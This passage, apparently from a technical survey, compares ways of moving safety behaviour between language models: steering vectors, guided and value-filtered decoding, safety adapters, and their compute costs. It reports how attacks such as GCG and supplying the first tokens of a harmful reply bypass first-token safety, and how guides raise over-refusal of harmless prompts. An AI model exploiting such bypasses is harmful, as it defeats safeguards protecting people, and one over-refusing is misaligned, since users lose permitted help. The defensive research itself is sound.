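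One solution is to measure the effect at many strengths. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the areas under the curves of effect against strength for the moved vector and the native one. A score of 1 means the moved vector steers as well as the native one, and 0 means it does not steer at all. The paper reports output quality separately, because a vector that works only at strengths that ruin the text could still score well on area. Sadeghi and Becker's method of matching the disturbance to neutral text is more useful to a developer, who needs to know how much safety a vector provides before it does too much damage.

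Testing a safety vector on neutral text is not enough, because the vector can leave encyclopaedia sentences almost unchanged and still make a model refuse questions about Python processes. A convincing test would compare the moved vector with the target model's native vector and a random one, at strengths that cause equal over-refusal, and count the harmful answers that remain. PRISM comes closest among these studies because it includes random and native vectors and limits lost accuracy, but its safety results rest on judges that often disagree. Sadeghi and Becker controlled side effects more carefully but did not test refusal. The evidence that a translated vector can make a model safer is therefore fairly good, but it is still uncertain how much of the effect the vector keeps.

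## How can one model make another safer during decoding?

A small, safe model can guide a larger one by shifting the larger model's next-token probabilities towards safer words. The same guide can serve many target models without the translation that steering vectors need. The main obstacle is that models from different families split text into different tokens. Newer methods can handle this mismatch, but the target still picks up some of the guide's faults, such as refusing harmless requests.

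### Combining the predictions of several models

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, steered a target model with two guides: an expert, trained on text with a desired quality, and an anti-expert, trained on text without it. The new probability of each token i is

p_new(i) ∝ p(i) × [p⁺(i) / p⁻(i)]^α

Here p is the target's own probability, p⁺ the expert's and p⁻ the anti-expert's, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The sign ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to 1. This is the same as adding α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the target's logits, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's logits.

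Suppose a target has three possible openings for its reply to the pipe-bomb question:

| Token | Target alone | Expert ÷ anti-expert | Product | New probability, α = 1 | New probability, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The expert considers "Sorry" three times as likely as the anti-expert does, which is enough to make it the likeliest opening.

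Liu and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. Their guides were copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. They measured toxicity as in the domain-adaptive training experiments, using 10,000 prompts. With α at 2, the guides lowered toxicity from 0.527 to 0.314. Guides built from the smallest GPT-2 lowered it slightly further, to 0.302, but the text was less fluent. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a useful anti-expert.

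Using two guides matters because the ratio cancels much of what they have in common. Both learned the style of online commenters, which the target should not pick up. When the non-toxic expert generated the continuations by itself, toxicity was 0.485, much higher than with the pair.

The same guides also worked, without retraining, on GPT-3 Ada, a model that OpenAI offered only through an online interface. Toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293, even though the interface gave probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. This result directly demonstrates portability, but GPT-3 uses GPT-2's vocabulary, and the test again covered toxic language, not refusal.

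Before applying the guides, DExperts also discards all but the target's most likely tokens, which together cover 90% of the probability. This stops the guides from introducing nonsense, but it could also block refusals. If a target almost never refuses, "Sorry" may be among the discarded tokens, and no value of α can restore it.

### Borrowing a smaller model's safety training

Proxy tuning uses the same formula with guides that many developers already have. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, took a small chat model as the expert and its base model as the anti-expert:

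z_new = z + (z_chat − z_base)

The term in brackets resembles a weight difference, but it measures how training changed the small model's predictions rather than its weights. It can therefore be added to the predictions of any model with the same vocabulary, whatever its size or family. The researchers used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model and compared the result with the official 70-billion-parameter chat model.

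| Test | Base model | Guided by the small pair | Official chat model | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen, lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm) | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.97 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 0.53 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 1.21 |
| Choosing the true answer (TruthfulQA) | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 0.65 |

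The guides transferred almost all of the small model's chat behavior but only part of its mathematical training. The guided model still solved more mathematics problems than the small chat model, which solved 23.0% on its own, so it kept some advantage from its size.

The perfect retention on ToxiGen is weak evidence about harder safety problems. ToxiGen gives a model a list of hateful statements and checks whether it adds another. The small chat model, the guided model and the official chat model all scored zero, so the test cannot distinguish between them. It also contains no requests for dangerous help.

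SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a single guide: a copy of the target with extra safety training. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, write its rule as

p_new = p + α(p_guide − p)

With α between 0 and 1, this is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities.

A copy of the target makes a well-matched guide, but each new target needs a new copy. Shen and colleagues tested SafeDecoding with other guides, using Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, as the target. Without a defence, an automated attack called GCG succeeded 96% of the time. It never succeeded against SafeDecoding with its original guide, but it succeeded 46% of the time when the guide was trained on different safety data and 92% of the time when the guide was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter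 model. Shen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and SafeDecoding's settings may have suited its original guide best. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that guides are interchangeable.

DExperts, proxy tuning and SafeDecoding all need a shared vocabulary because they combine the models' predictions entry by entry. If entry 512 stood for "Sorry" in the guide and "river" in the target, a guide that raised the probability of "Sorry" would make the target more likely to write "river". The vocabularies may also differ in length, leaving some entries without a counterpart.

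### Why the first few tokens matter

A guide model may need to influence only the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues reported in 2025 that safety training acts mostly on the first few output tokens. These tokens affect the rest of the reply because the model predicts each token from the text before it. Even a base model will probably continue a refusal that begins "I cannot help with", because such sentences usually continue that way in its training data. If the reply begins "Sure, here are the steps", the model will probably list them.

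Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) developed AlignBeam, which mixes a guide model's predictions into the opening of a reply and then lets the target model finish alone. They tested how the length of the mixing affects refusals, using the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests. The model refused 17.5% of the requests by itself and 30.4% when AlignBeam ran without any mixing. Mixing for three tokens raised this to 92.7%. Extending the mixing to 20 tokens added less than 5 percentage points but increased over-refusal on another set of prompts from 22.7% to 32.4%.

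Mixing for three tokens is not always enough. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model trained for mathematics, sometimes wrote a refusal under the guide's influence and then gave the harmful answer anyway. Chawla and colleagues had to extend the mixing from 6 tokens to 20 for this model, and even that did not eliminate the problem. A brief intervention works only if the target tends to continue a refusal once it has started one.

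An attacker who can write the start of the reply can also get around such a defence. In Shen and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, supplying the first ten tokens of a harmful answer worked 66.7% of the time without a defence and 65.8% with SafeDecoding. Their method, NGSD, lowered the success rate to 4.9% by monitoring the whole reply. At each token, it measures how much the target's and guide's predictions differ and adds this to a running total that fades over time. The guide influences the next token only when the total crosses a threshold. Before the reply begins, the target also rates how risky the request is, which sets α to 0.1 or 0.9.

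NGSD used one small guide model for several Llama 2 models, including Vicuna. It also reduced performance on ordinary tasks less than SafeDecoding did. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 81.5% of GSM8K problems by itself, 78.8% with NGSD and 68.7% with SafeDecoding.

Intervening at every token can do much worse damage. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the logits of an uncensored model from those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At full strength, this cut harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55%, but a model judge almost never preferred the resulting text to a reference answer. Applying the same subtraction only after a safety classifier had flagged part of a reply cut harmful replies further, to 4.57%, and the judge preferred the model's answer 49.63% of the time.

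Subtracting all of one model's logits from another's ranks tokens by the ratio of their probabilities under the two models, which helps explain the collapse. A nonsensical token with probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.0001 has a ratio of 2, so it ranks above a sensible token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, whose ratio is 1.2. DExperts avoids this by multiplying the ratio by the target model's own probability, so a token also has to be plausible to rank highly.

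### Translating tokens between vocabularies

AlignBeam removes the need for a shared vocabulary by using text as the common ground. At each mixed step, the software takes the guide's 50 likeliest tokens, converts each one to text and splits that text again with the target's tokenizer. If the result is a single target token d, its score is

f(d) = α p_guide + (1 − α) p_target(d)

If the text of a guide token splits into several target tokens, the default version drops that token and rescales the remaining scores to add up to 1. It drops about 12% of the guide's tokens when the two models come from different families.

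In the pipe-bomb example, suppose the guide gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.8, and "Sure" and "Unfortunately" 0.1 each. The target's tokenizer splits "Unfortunately" in two, so AlignBeam drops it. With α at 0.5, "Sorry" scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 and "Sure" scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35. After rescaling, their probabilities are 0.61 and 0.39. "Well" is not on the guide's list, so the target cannot output it. Unlike DExperts, AlignBeam can therefore introduce a refusal to which the target gives a very low probability, but it can also block a specialist term missing from the guide's list.

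The full method starts three replies from the three highest-scoring tokens and normally mixes for six tokens. The target model then completes all three replies, and a model judge picks the safest.

Chawla and colleagues used the same guide, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for five targets with 7 to 8 billion parameters, four of which had a different vocabulary from the guide. The table shows refusal rates, in percent, on AdvBench and on WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts disguise their harmful purpose.

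| Target model | AdvBench: before | AdvBench: after | WildJailbreak: before | WildJailbreak: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 | 94.4 | 13.3 | 19.7 |
| MedLlama-3-8B | 40.2 | 91.7 | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6 | 94.8 | 42.7 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 11.2 | 80.6 | 11.5 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 91.9 | 95.8 | 16.1 | 20.9 |
| Average | 38.1 | 91.5 | 19.5 | 21.0 |

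This is strong evidence that one guide can work across several model families against direct requests. The same guide also raised AdvBench refusals in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model from 16.4% to 87.3%. Its average gain against disguised requests was only 1.5 points.

The refusal rates come from matching replies against 22 stock phrases, including "sorry" and "illegal". A classifier trained to recognise harmful answers rated an average of 66.5% of the AdvBench replies harmless before the intervention and 97.2% after it. This gain is smaller than the gain in refusal rate, partly because the classifier counted incoherent replies from the unguided models as harmless.

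Meta's own post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B makes it possible to estimate retention. The table shows the percentage of replies that each test's classifier did not label harmful.

| Test | Base model | With AlignBeam | Meta's Instruct version | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench, standard | 49.1 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.92 |
| Sorry-Bench | 34.9 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 0.81 |
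| HarmBench, with context | 53.2 | 80.7 | 98.4 | 0.61 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.5 | 30.1 | 62.2 | 0.21 |

The guide thus replaces most of Meta's safety training on simple requests and about a fifth of it on disguised ones.

Some of the effect on simple requests does not depend on the guide's safety training. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the guide with its own base model, Llama-3.1-8B still refused 69.4% of AdvBench requests. A simpler baseline used no guide and started every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because". It refused 97.7%, compared with AlignBeam's 94.4%, and the classifier rated the two about equally safe. It also refused slightly more of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard (23.7% against 22.3%). For a base model that faces direct requests, a fixed opening may be nearly as good as a guide.

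The evidence that the method preserves usefulness is also limited. The medical model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell only from 13.1% to 12.7%, but random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the model had little accuracy to lose. The mathematics model's GSM8K score, which fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, is better evidence. In both tests, Chawla and colleagues used a milder configuration than in the safety tests, with a more permissive prompt for the guide and no judge, so they did not show that the stronger configuration preserves accuracy equally well.

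### What the target inherits from its guide

The target inherits the guide's over-refusal along with its caution. With AlignBeam, Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. In a separate run with the same settings, it reached only 24.4%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The rate also appears to be calculated over all 450 XSTest prompts, 200 of which are harmful, so some of the added refusals may be correct. On OR-Bench-Hard, the rate rose from 11.0% to 22.3%, which is easier to interpret because those prompts are all harmless.

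Lowering α does little to reduce over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, over-refusal stayed between 18% and 20% for every α from 0.10 to 0.75, while refusals of harmful requests rose steeply until α reached 0.50. Choosing a better guide helps more. Chawla and colleagues guided Qwen2.5-7B with two chat models from its own family. With the 7-billion-parameter guide, the target refused 94.6% of standard HarmBench requests and 41.1% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. It did worse on both benchmarks with the 0.5-billion-parameter guide, refusing 70.7% and 62.8%.

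A weak guide can also make a fairly safe target more dangerous. Adding AlignBeam to Meta's Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B reduced the share of harmless replies on WildJailbreak from 62.2% to 52.0%. In a version of that model fine-tuned for wealth management, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the poor WildJailbreak results mainly to the short mixing window, because the harmful part of a reply may come after the window ends. But a short window alone would not have weakened the models' own resistance. More probably, the guide failed to recognise some of the disguised requests and steered the target towards answering them.

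The finance model's results on WildJailbreak fit this explanation. Its refusal rate fell from 42.7% to 33.2%, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to safe replies that used unfamiliar wording. But the classifier, which does not depend on stock phrases, also rated slightly fewer replies harmless (41.4%, compared with 43.2%).

DExperts and proxy tuning should pass on fewer of these faults, because a mistake that the expert and anti-expert share cancels out. They still pass on behavior introduced by the expert's safety training, such as refusing questions about killing a Python process. A developer therefore has to test the guide for over-refusal and missed attacks before using it, then test each combination of guide and target.

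### Filtering tokens by their expected safety

Value-filtered decoding relies on a prediction of whether the target's own reply will be safe, rather than on another model's choice of words. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value V of an unfinished reply as the probability that the finished reply will be safe if the target continues as usual. The software rejects any next token that would bring V below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged.

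Suppose the values after "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" are 0.2, 0.95 and 0.7. With c at 0.5, the filter removes "Sure", and the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Well" rise from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.75 and 0.25. With c at 0.1, nothing changes. In practice, the software draws a token, checks its value and, if the token fails, tries up to 39 more. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest value.

The filter is meant to avoid unnecessary interventions, which are changes to replies that would have been safe anyway. If the values are exact and the target answers a given prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe replies that the filter changes is at most

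[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

For a prompt with p = 0.9, the odds of an unsafe reply start at 1 to 9. As a safe reply unfolds, these odds go up and down but do not rise on average. A quantity that behaves this way and cannot be negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The probability of a safe reply can fall below a threshold of 0.5 only if the odds reach 1 to 1, nine times their starting value, so the filter changes at most one in nine safe replies.

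In practice, the values are estimates, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c by experiment. They run the target on about 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe replies and set the threshold so that the filter would change no more than a chosen share of them. This limit holds even for a poor estimator, as long as the held-out prompts resemble later prompts. The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations, where 84% of the replies were safe without the filter.

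| Limit on changed safe replies | Safe replies | Helpful replies | All replies left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |

The actual rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the limit, but safety did not measurably improve at the strictest limit. The filter changed about 17% of all replies at that setting, and safe replies make up at most about 4 of those 17 percentage points. Most of the changed replies were therefore unsafe before the filter changed them. Many apparently stayed unsafe, which can happen when the target gives the same answer in other words after a token is blocked.

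The filter had to change more than half of all replies to make 93.5% of them safe. It was still more selective than Einbinder and colleagues' comparison methods, which changed every reply. The same Llama model labelled the training examples for the value estimator and judged the final replies, which may make the method look better than it is. However, the model's labels matched the researchers' own on 256 of 280 examples.

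### Would a value model work for another target?

A value model trained on one target is unlikely to work for another without adaptation. Einbinder and colleagues' version is a small network that takes the target's hidden states as input, so, like a steering vector, it does not match another model's activations without translation. Value-filtered decoding therefore depends on the target's internals, even though it changes only which tokens are chosen.

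A value model that read plain text would avoid this mismatch, but its predictions could still be wrong because V depends on what a particular model will write next. After "To build a pipe bomb, you", a well-trained chat model might usually give a warning, so V could be 0.8. An uncensored model would probably give instructions, so V could be 0.1. A value model trained on the chat model would let the uncensored one continue.

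A developer could reset the threshold using safe replies from the new target. That would restore the limit on unnecessary interventions, because the limit does not require accurate values, but it would not restore the safety benefit. If the transferred value model could not tell safe replies from unsafe ones, the new threshold would have to be so low that the filter caught very little.

Einbinder and colleagues added random noise to the value model's estimates, but did not try the model on a different target. On HH-RLHF, safety stayed between 92.5% and 94.5% even with heavy noise. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, it fell from 93.5% to between 85% and 92%. This suggests that the filter can tolerate some error, but errors from a transferred value model would be systematic and could favour the same kind of harmful reply every time. Transferred probes kept most of their accuracy in Sadeghi and Becker's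 experiments, so translating the new target's hidden states might work, but it would need its own test.

### What access do these methods require?

| Method | Access to the target | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Probabilities of at least the likeliest tokens, at every step | An expert and an anti-expert with the target's vocabulary |
| Proxy tuning | The same | A small model before and after safety training, with the target's vocabulary |
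| SafeDecoding | Weights, to train the guide, and then probabilities | Safety data for each new target |
| AlignBeam | Probabilities of the tokens that the guide suggests | A safe chat model with any vocabulary |
| Value-filtered decoding | Hidden states at every step | Labelled replies from the target, for training and for setting the threshold |

Each method also has to control which token comes next, and running extra models or checks slows the reply. A developer who runs an open model can meet all of these requirements, but a customer who can only exchange text with a closed model can meet none. Pan and colleagues list this dependence on access to a model's internals as a common limit of decoding-time methods.

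Some providers have offered partial access to a model's token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues used proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, its interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. They improved its answers about recent events but did not test safety. Five tokens may be too few to make a model safer, because if all five would start a compliant answer to a harmful request, the guide cannot promote a refusal.

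## What does each approach cost to build, move and run?

Training a model for safety takes a lot of resources at the start but adds no computing to each reply. Guiding it during decoding takes few resources to set up but adds computing to every token. Which approach uses fewer resources overall depends mainly on how much text each model will write. Weight differences, edits and steering vectors take little computing to apply, but developers still have to tune and test them on every target, which can take more resources than the intervention itself.

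For n target models, the total cost is

C = B + nM + gT

B is the one-time cost of building the intervention. M is the cost of preparing each target, including tuning and testing. The last term is g, the extra cost of each generated token, times T, the total number of tokens generated across all targets.

These terms can all be measured in arithmetic operations. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses a standard approximation in which a model with N parameters needs about 6N operations for each token it trains on and about 2N for each token it reads or writes in use.

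| Method | Build once (B) | Prepare each target, before testing (M) | Extra per token (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Collecting the text | 6N per training token, or about 4N with an adapter | None |
| Weight difference | One or two training runs | About 2N in total, plus a search for the strength | None |
| Model editing | One example | A few training steps, plus tuning | None, or a longer prompt |
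| Steering vector | Example requests | Running the examples, then a search for the layer and strength | Almost none |
| Guided decoding | Training or finding a guide | A search for the strength | 2 operations per guide parameter |

### Preparing a new target

Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight. Training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters learned as well as full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary post-training size, though the tests covered instructions and reasoning, not safety. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing those results, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, says adapters need about 67% of the computing of full fine-tuning, which gives the 4N in the table. If the target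 model writes its own training replies, generating 5 million tokens and training on them twice takes about a sixth more computing than the training alone.

Adding a weight difference takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, the same number of operations as generating a single token. For a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per weight, the difference is a 140-gigabyte file, so copying it may well take longer than the arithmetic. There is no good measured figure for the remaining work of choosing how strongly to apply the difference and checking the result.

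Some editing methods need a lot of computation before they can make any edits. MEMIT, which changes facts stored in a model, first runs Wikipedia text through it to record what the edit should leave alone. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, report that this takes about 40 hours for Llama-2-7B on one graphics processor (GPU). They cut it to minutes by collecting fewer records. MEMIT's formula needs roughly as many independent records as the edited matrix has inputs, which is 16,384 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The original method collected 44 million per layer. On Llama-2-7B, ten times the minimum gave nearly the same results as the full set.

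Each edit also takes time. *Learning to Edit* (2024) timed MEMIT at 150 seconds per edit and ordinary fine-tuning at 59. These times are for factual edits, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that MEMIT cannot be applied directly to harmful replies because it needs a named entity to edit. DINM edits from one example and avoids the Wikipedia step, but we have no comparable time for it that includes the tuning each model needs.

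Most of the work with steering vectors is finding the right layer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for honesty and compassion from 50 scenarios each. Steering worked best at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, about a third of the way through the model, but around layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, which is halfway. Neither the layer number nor its relative depth carried over.

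A developer might test a vector at five strengths in each of Llama's 80 layers, using the 112 scenarios that Herbster and colleagues used to test honesty. With 300-token replies, this search would generate 13.4 million tokens and use nearly half as much compute as fully fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens. Testing only every fourth layer would cut the search's compute by three-quarters. Translating a vector from another model doesn't avoid the search, since Bonás and colleagues still had to choose a layer and strength for each target model.

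Once the developer has made these choices, steering adds very little computation or delay. Llama-3.3-70B took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with the three methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, a difference within measurement noise. They timed one reply at a time, so the result may not hold for a busy server. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calculates that adding a vector to Llama-2-7B increases the work per token by about one part in three million. A 100-token steering prompt increases the work per generated token by 0.41%. The model also has to read the prompt, and this is most of the initial work when the user's request is short.

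More elaborate steering can be slower. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) measured a method that uses a second network to compute a vector for each request. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the method made processing the prompt take 3.5 times as long but did not slow the generation of later tokens.

### Testing every target

A developer has to test every target model, whatever the method. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) estimates that running one benchmark on one model takes about 192,000 tokens, including those used by a model judge. The estimate assumes 1,000 questions with 20-token answers, but safety tests need longer answers.

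They also need several answers to each prompt. If a prompt draws a harmful reply 2% of the time, there is a 94% chance that three attempts will all look safe. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* puts the cost of testing one model on 225 prompts at about $0.06 with 3 attempts per prompt and $0.95 with 50. The larger test uses about 20 million tokens, half of them for the judge, which works out to roughly 5 cents per million tokens. At $5 per million, the same test would cost about $100.

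Testing only for safety would miss some of the damage an intervention can do. The simplest method in Herbster and colleagues' study raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100 under a system prompt that told it to deceive, but lowered its accuracy on general knowledge by about 13 points. A method that corrected only the tokens that seemed dishonest raised the honesty score to 62 and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

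### What a guide adds to each token

Guided decoding runs the guides alongside the target. If the guides have G parameters in total and the target has N, the guides add 2G operations per token, and in theory each token takes 1 + G/N times as long as it would without them.

Liu and colleagues timed proxy tuning with two 7-billion-parameter guides. For a 13-billion-parameter target, they measured a 2.5-fold slowdown, compared with 2.1-fold from the formula. For a 70-billion-parameter target, they measured 1.6-fold, compared with 1.2-fold. Part of the gap arose because the software ran the three models one after another. A pilot version that ran them at the same time was about as fast as an ordinary tuned model but used three GPUs instead of one. AlignBeam's overhead is two-fold to five-fold.

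A replication of DExperts found a much larger slowdown. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) guided GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) with an expert and an anti-expert of the same size. This reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.2% to zero but increased the time to generate 20 tokens from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds.

This tenfold ratio may not hold for large targets. Running three models of equal size takes three times the computation of running one, so the remaining factor of about three probably comes from the software and limited GPU memory that Surana and colleagues describe. The computation triples only because the guides are as large as the target. Two guides as small as these would add only 0.3% to the operations of a 70-billion-parameter target, though they would have to share its vocabulary and still be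 good enough to guide it.

Surana and colleagues also report that generation took 3.2 seconds, up from 2.0, on prompts designed to draw out subtle hate speech. They had raised the length from 20 to 30 tokens for this test, which alone would increase the time to 3.0 seconds. They suggest that DExperts does more computation on difficult prompts, but it performs the same calculation for every token, whatever the prompt.

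### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose a developer can either train a target with N parameters on D tokens, or train a guide with N_g parameters on the same data and run it with an untrained anti-expert. Training the target costs 6ND. Guiding costs 6N_gD to train the guide and 2G for each of the T generated tokens. The two are equal when

T = 3D(N − N_g) / G

Take a 70-billion-parameter target, two 7-billion-parameter guides and 20,000 training examples of 250 tokens, each used twice. D is then 10 million, and the break-even point is

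3 × 10 million × (70 − 7) / 14 = 135 million tokens

The figure is about 135 million tokens, or 450,000 replies of 300 tokens each. It rises to 150 million if a suitable guide already exists and falls to 85 million if the developer trains the target with an adapter.

Liu and colleagues took 39 hours and 20 minutes on four GPUs to train an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, and 2 hours and 35 minutes to fully fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter guide. Guided generation, on five GPUs, took 32 seconds longer per 512-token reply. Based on these timings, training the large model uses less GPU time in total after roughly 3,300 replies, or 1.7 million tokens. For a larger dataset of trivia questions, this happens after about 20 million tokens.

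Based on the operation count, the break-even point for mathematics would be about 25 million tokens, assuming 200 tokens per problem. The measured figure is much lower because the researchers generated one reply at a time, which leaves most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. A server that answers many users at once leaves less of that capacity idle, so its break-even point should be closer to the operation-count estimate. Neither figure accounts for the difference in accuracy between the two methods. The trained model solved 63.0% of the problems and the guided one solved 53.9%.

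The next table uses the same assumptions for one heavily used model and for fifty lightly used ones, all with 70 billion parameters. The figures, in units of 10¹⁸ operations, include the 80-layer search for steering and 50 attempts at each of 225 test prompts for every target, but not the operations used by the judge.

| Method | One model, 10 billion tokens | Fifty models, 10 million tokens each |
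|---|---|---|
| Train each target | 5.6 | 281 |
| Build a steering vector for each target | 3.3 | 165 |
| Train one guide and use it for every target | 282 | 99 |

Guiding costs fifty times as much as training for the heavily used model, but about a third as much for the fifty lightly used models. Which approach is cheaper depends mainly on how much text each model generates. The number of models matters less, since the break-even point rises only from 135 million tokens for one model to 150 million per model for fifty.

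Testing accounts for most of the cost of guiding the fifty models. Without testing, guiding would cost 14 units and training would cost 210. Sharing a guide greatly reduces the training needed but doesn't reduce the testing. If all fifty models came from one base and stayed close to it, a single weight difference would cost even less, about 75 units, nearly all for testing.

### Using the guide to save time

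A guide can also speed up the target. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The software keeps the drafted tokens before the first rejected one.

*Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) uses a small safe model as both the drafter and the guide. The method, SSD, tracks the share of drafted tokens that pass the check in each block of seven. When the share is high, the two models agree, and SSD mostly chooses among tokens that are likely under both. A low share suggests that the target is about to answer a request that the guide would refuse. SSD then gives the guide more weight and allows tokens that are likely under only one model, so it can produce a refusal even if the target alone would almost never do so.

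The guide was TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to recover after a harmful opening. When an attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded against Llama-2-13B 32.4% of the time without SSD and 5.5% with it. SSD took 29% less time per token than ordinary decoding on this model and 11% less on the 7-billion-parameter version, while SafeDecoding was slightly slower than ordinary decoding on both. Over-refusal on the 7-billion-parameter model rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%, but the 13-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5%.

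SSD's time saving was measured on 50 prompts against ordinary decoding. A company that already uses speculative decoding starts from a faster baseline and might save no time. SSD also needed different strength settings for Vicuna, so it still requires tuning.

The guide can come from a different model family than the target, but the two must share a vocabulary, as with SafeDecoding. Ordinary speculative decoding no longer requires a shared vocabulary. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (2025) describes a method that translates the draft through text, much as AlignBeam does. That method is designed to leave the target's output probabilities unchanged, so it makes the model faster but not safer. A version of SSD for different vocabularies would have to translate the guide's predictions as well as the draft.

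### Reusing the target's own computation

Another way to lower the cost per token is to let the safety component reuse work that the target has already done. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, attach a small network that reads the target's activations but never changes them. It can act as a classifier, or it can produce its own logits, which the software mixes with the target's:

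z_new = λz + (1 − λ)z_adapter

A lower λ gives the adapter more influence. In the targeted version, a classifier of the same kind first checks the request, and the adapter affects the reply only if the request looks unsafe.

On Zephyr-7B, a chat model without specific safety training, the targeted version reduced a measure of useful help with forbidden requests by 93% and kept 98% of the model's conversation score. Ordinary adapter training matched that reduction but kept only 90% of the score. The targeted version added less than 2% to the computation. Much of its advantage came from the classifier, since the same adapter without it reduced harmful help by only 45% at its best setting.

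The adapter takes little compute to run because it relies on one network's activations, but this also makes it hard to move. Each new target model needs its own adapter, which Krishna and colleagues train first on general text and then on safety preferences. In the cost formula, this design has a very small g and a substantial M, so it suits one heavily used model much better than fifty lightly used ones.

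### Who can use each method?

A model's developer can use all of these methods. A company that hosts open weights can use nearly all of them, but it may lack the hardware for full fine-tuning or the earlier version of the model needed to calculate a weight difference. Adapters need less hardware to train, and they make it cheaper to offer many variants because one server can hold a single base model and many adapters for it.

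A customer who sees only text is limited to a system prompt, fine-tuning if the provider sells it, or a separate safety classifier that checks requests and replies. In Krishna and colleagues' comparison, a separate classifier as large as the target doubled the computation. One with 25 million parameters added less than 1%, but it was much worse at spotting invented claims in summaries. It scored 0.61, compared with 0.89 for the large one and 0.5 for guessing.

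## Which approach wins when they are tested side by side?

When researchers test several approaches on the same model, a good prompt usually comes first or close to it. Fine-tuning tends to come next, and simple steering vectors do much worse. But the largest of these tests measure how well a method gets a model to bring up a topic, not whether it refuses harmful requests, and none includes a separate guide model. In nearly all of them, researchers also build each intervention in the model that will use it, so the rankings are weak evidence about which approach works best when moved to another model.

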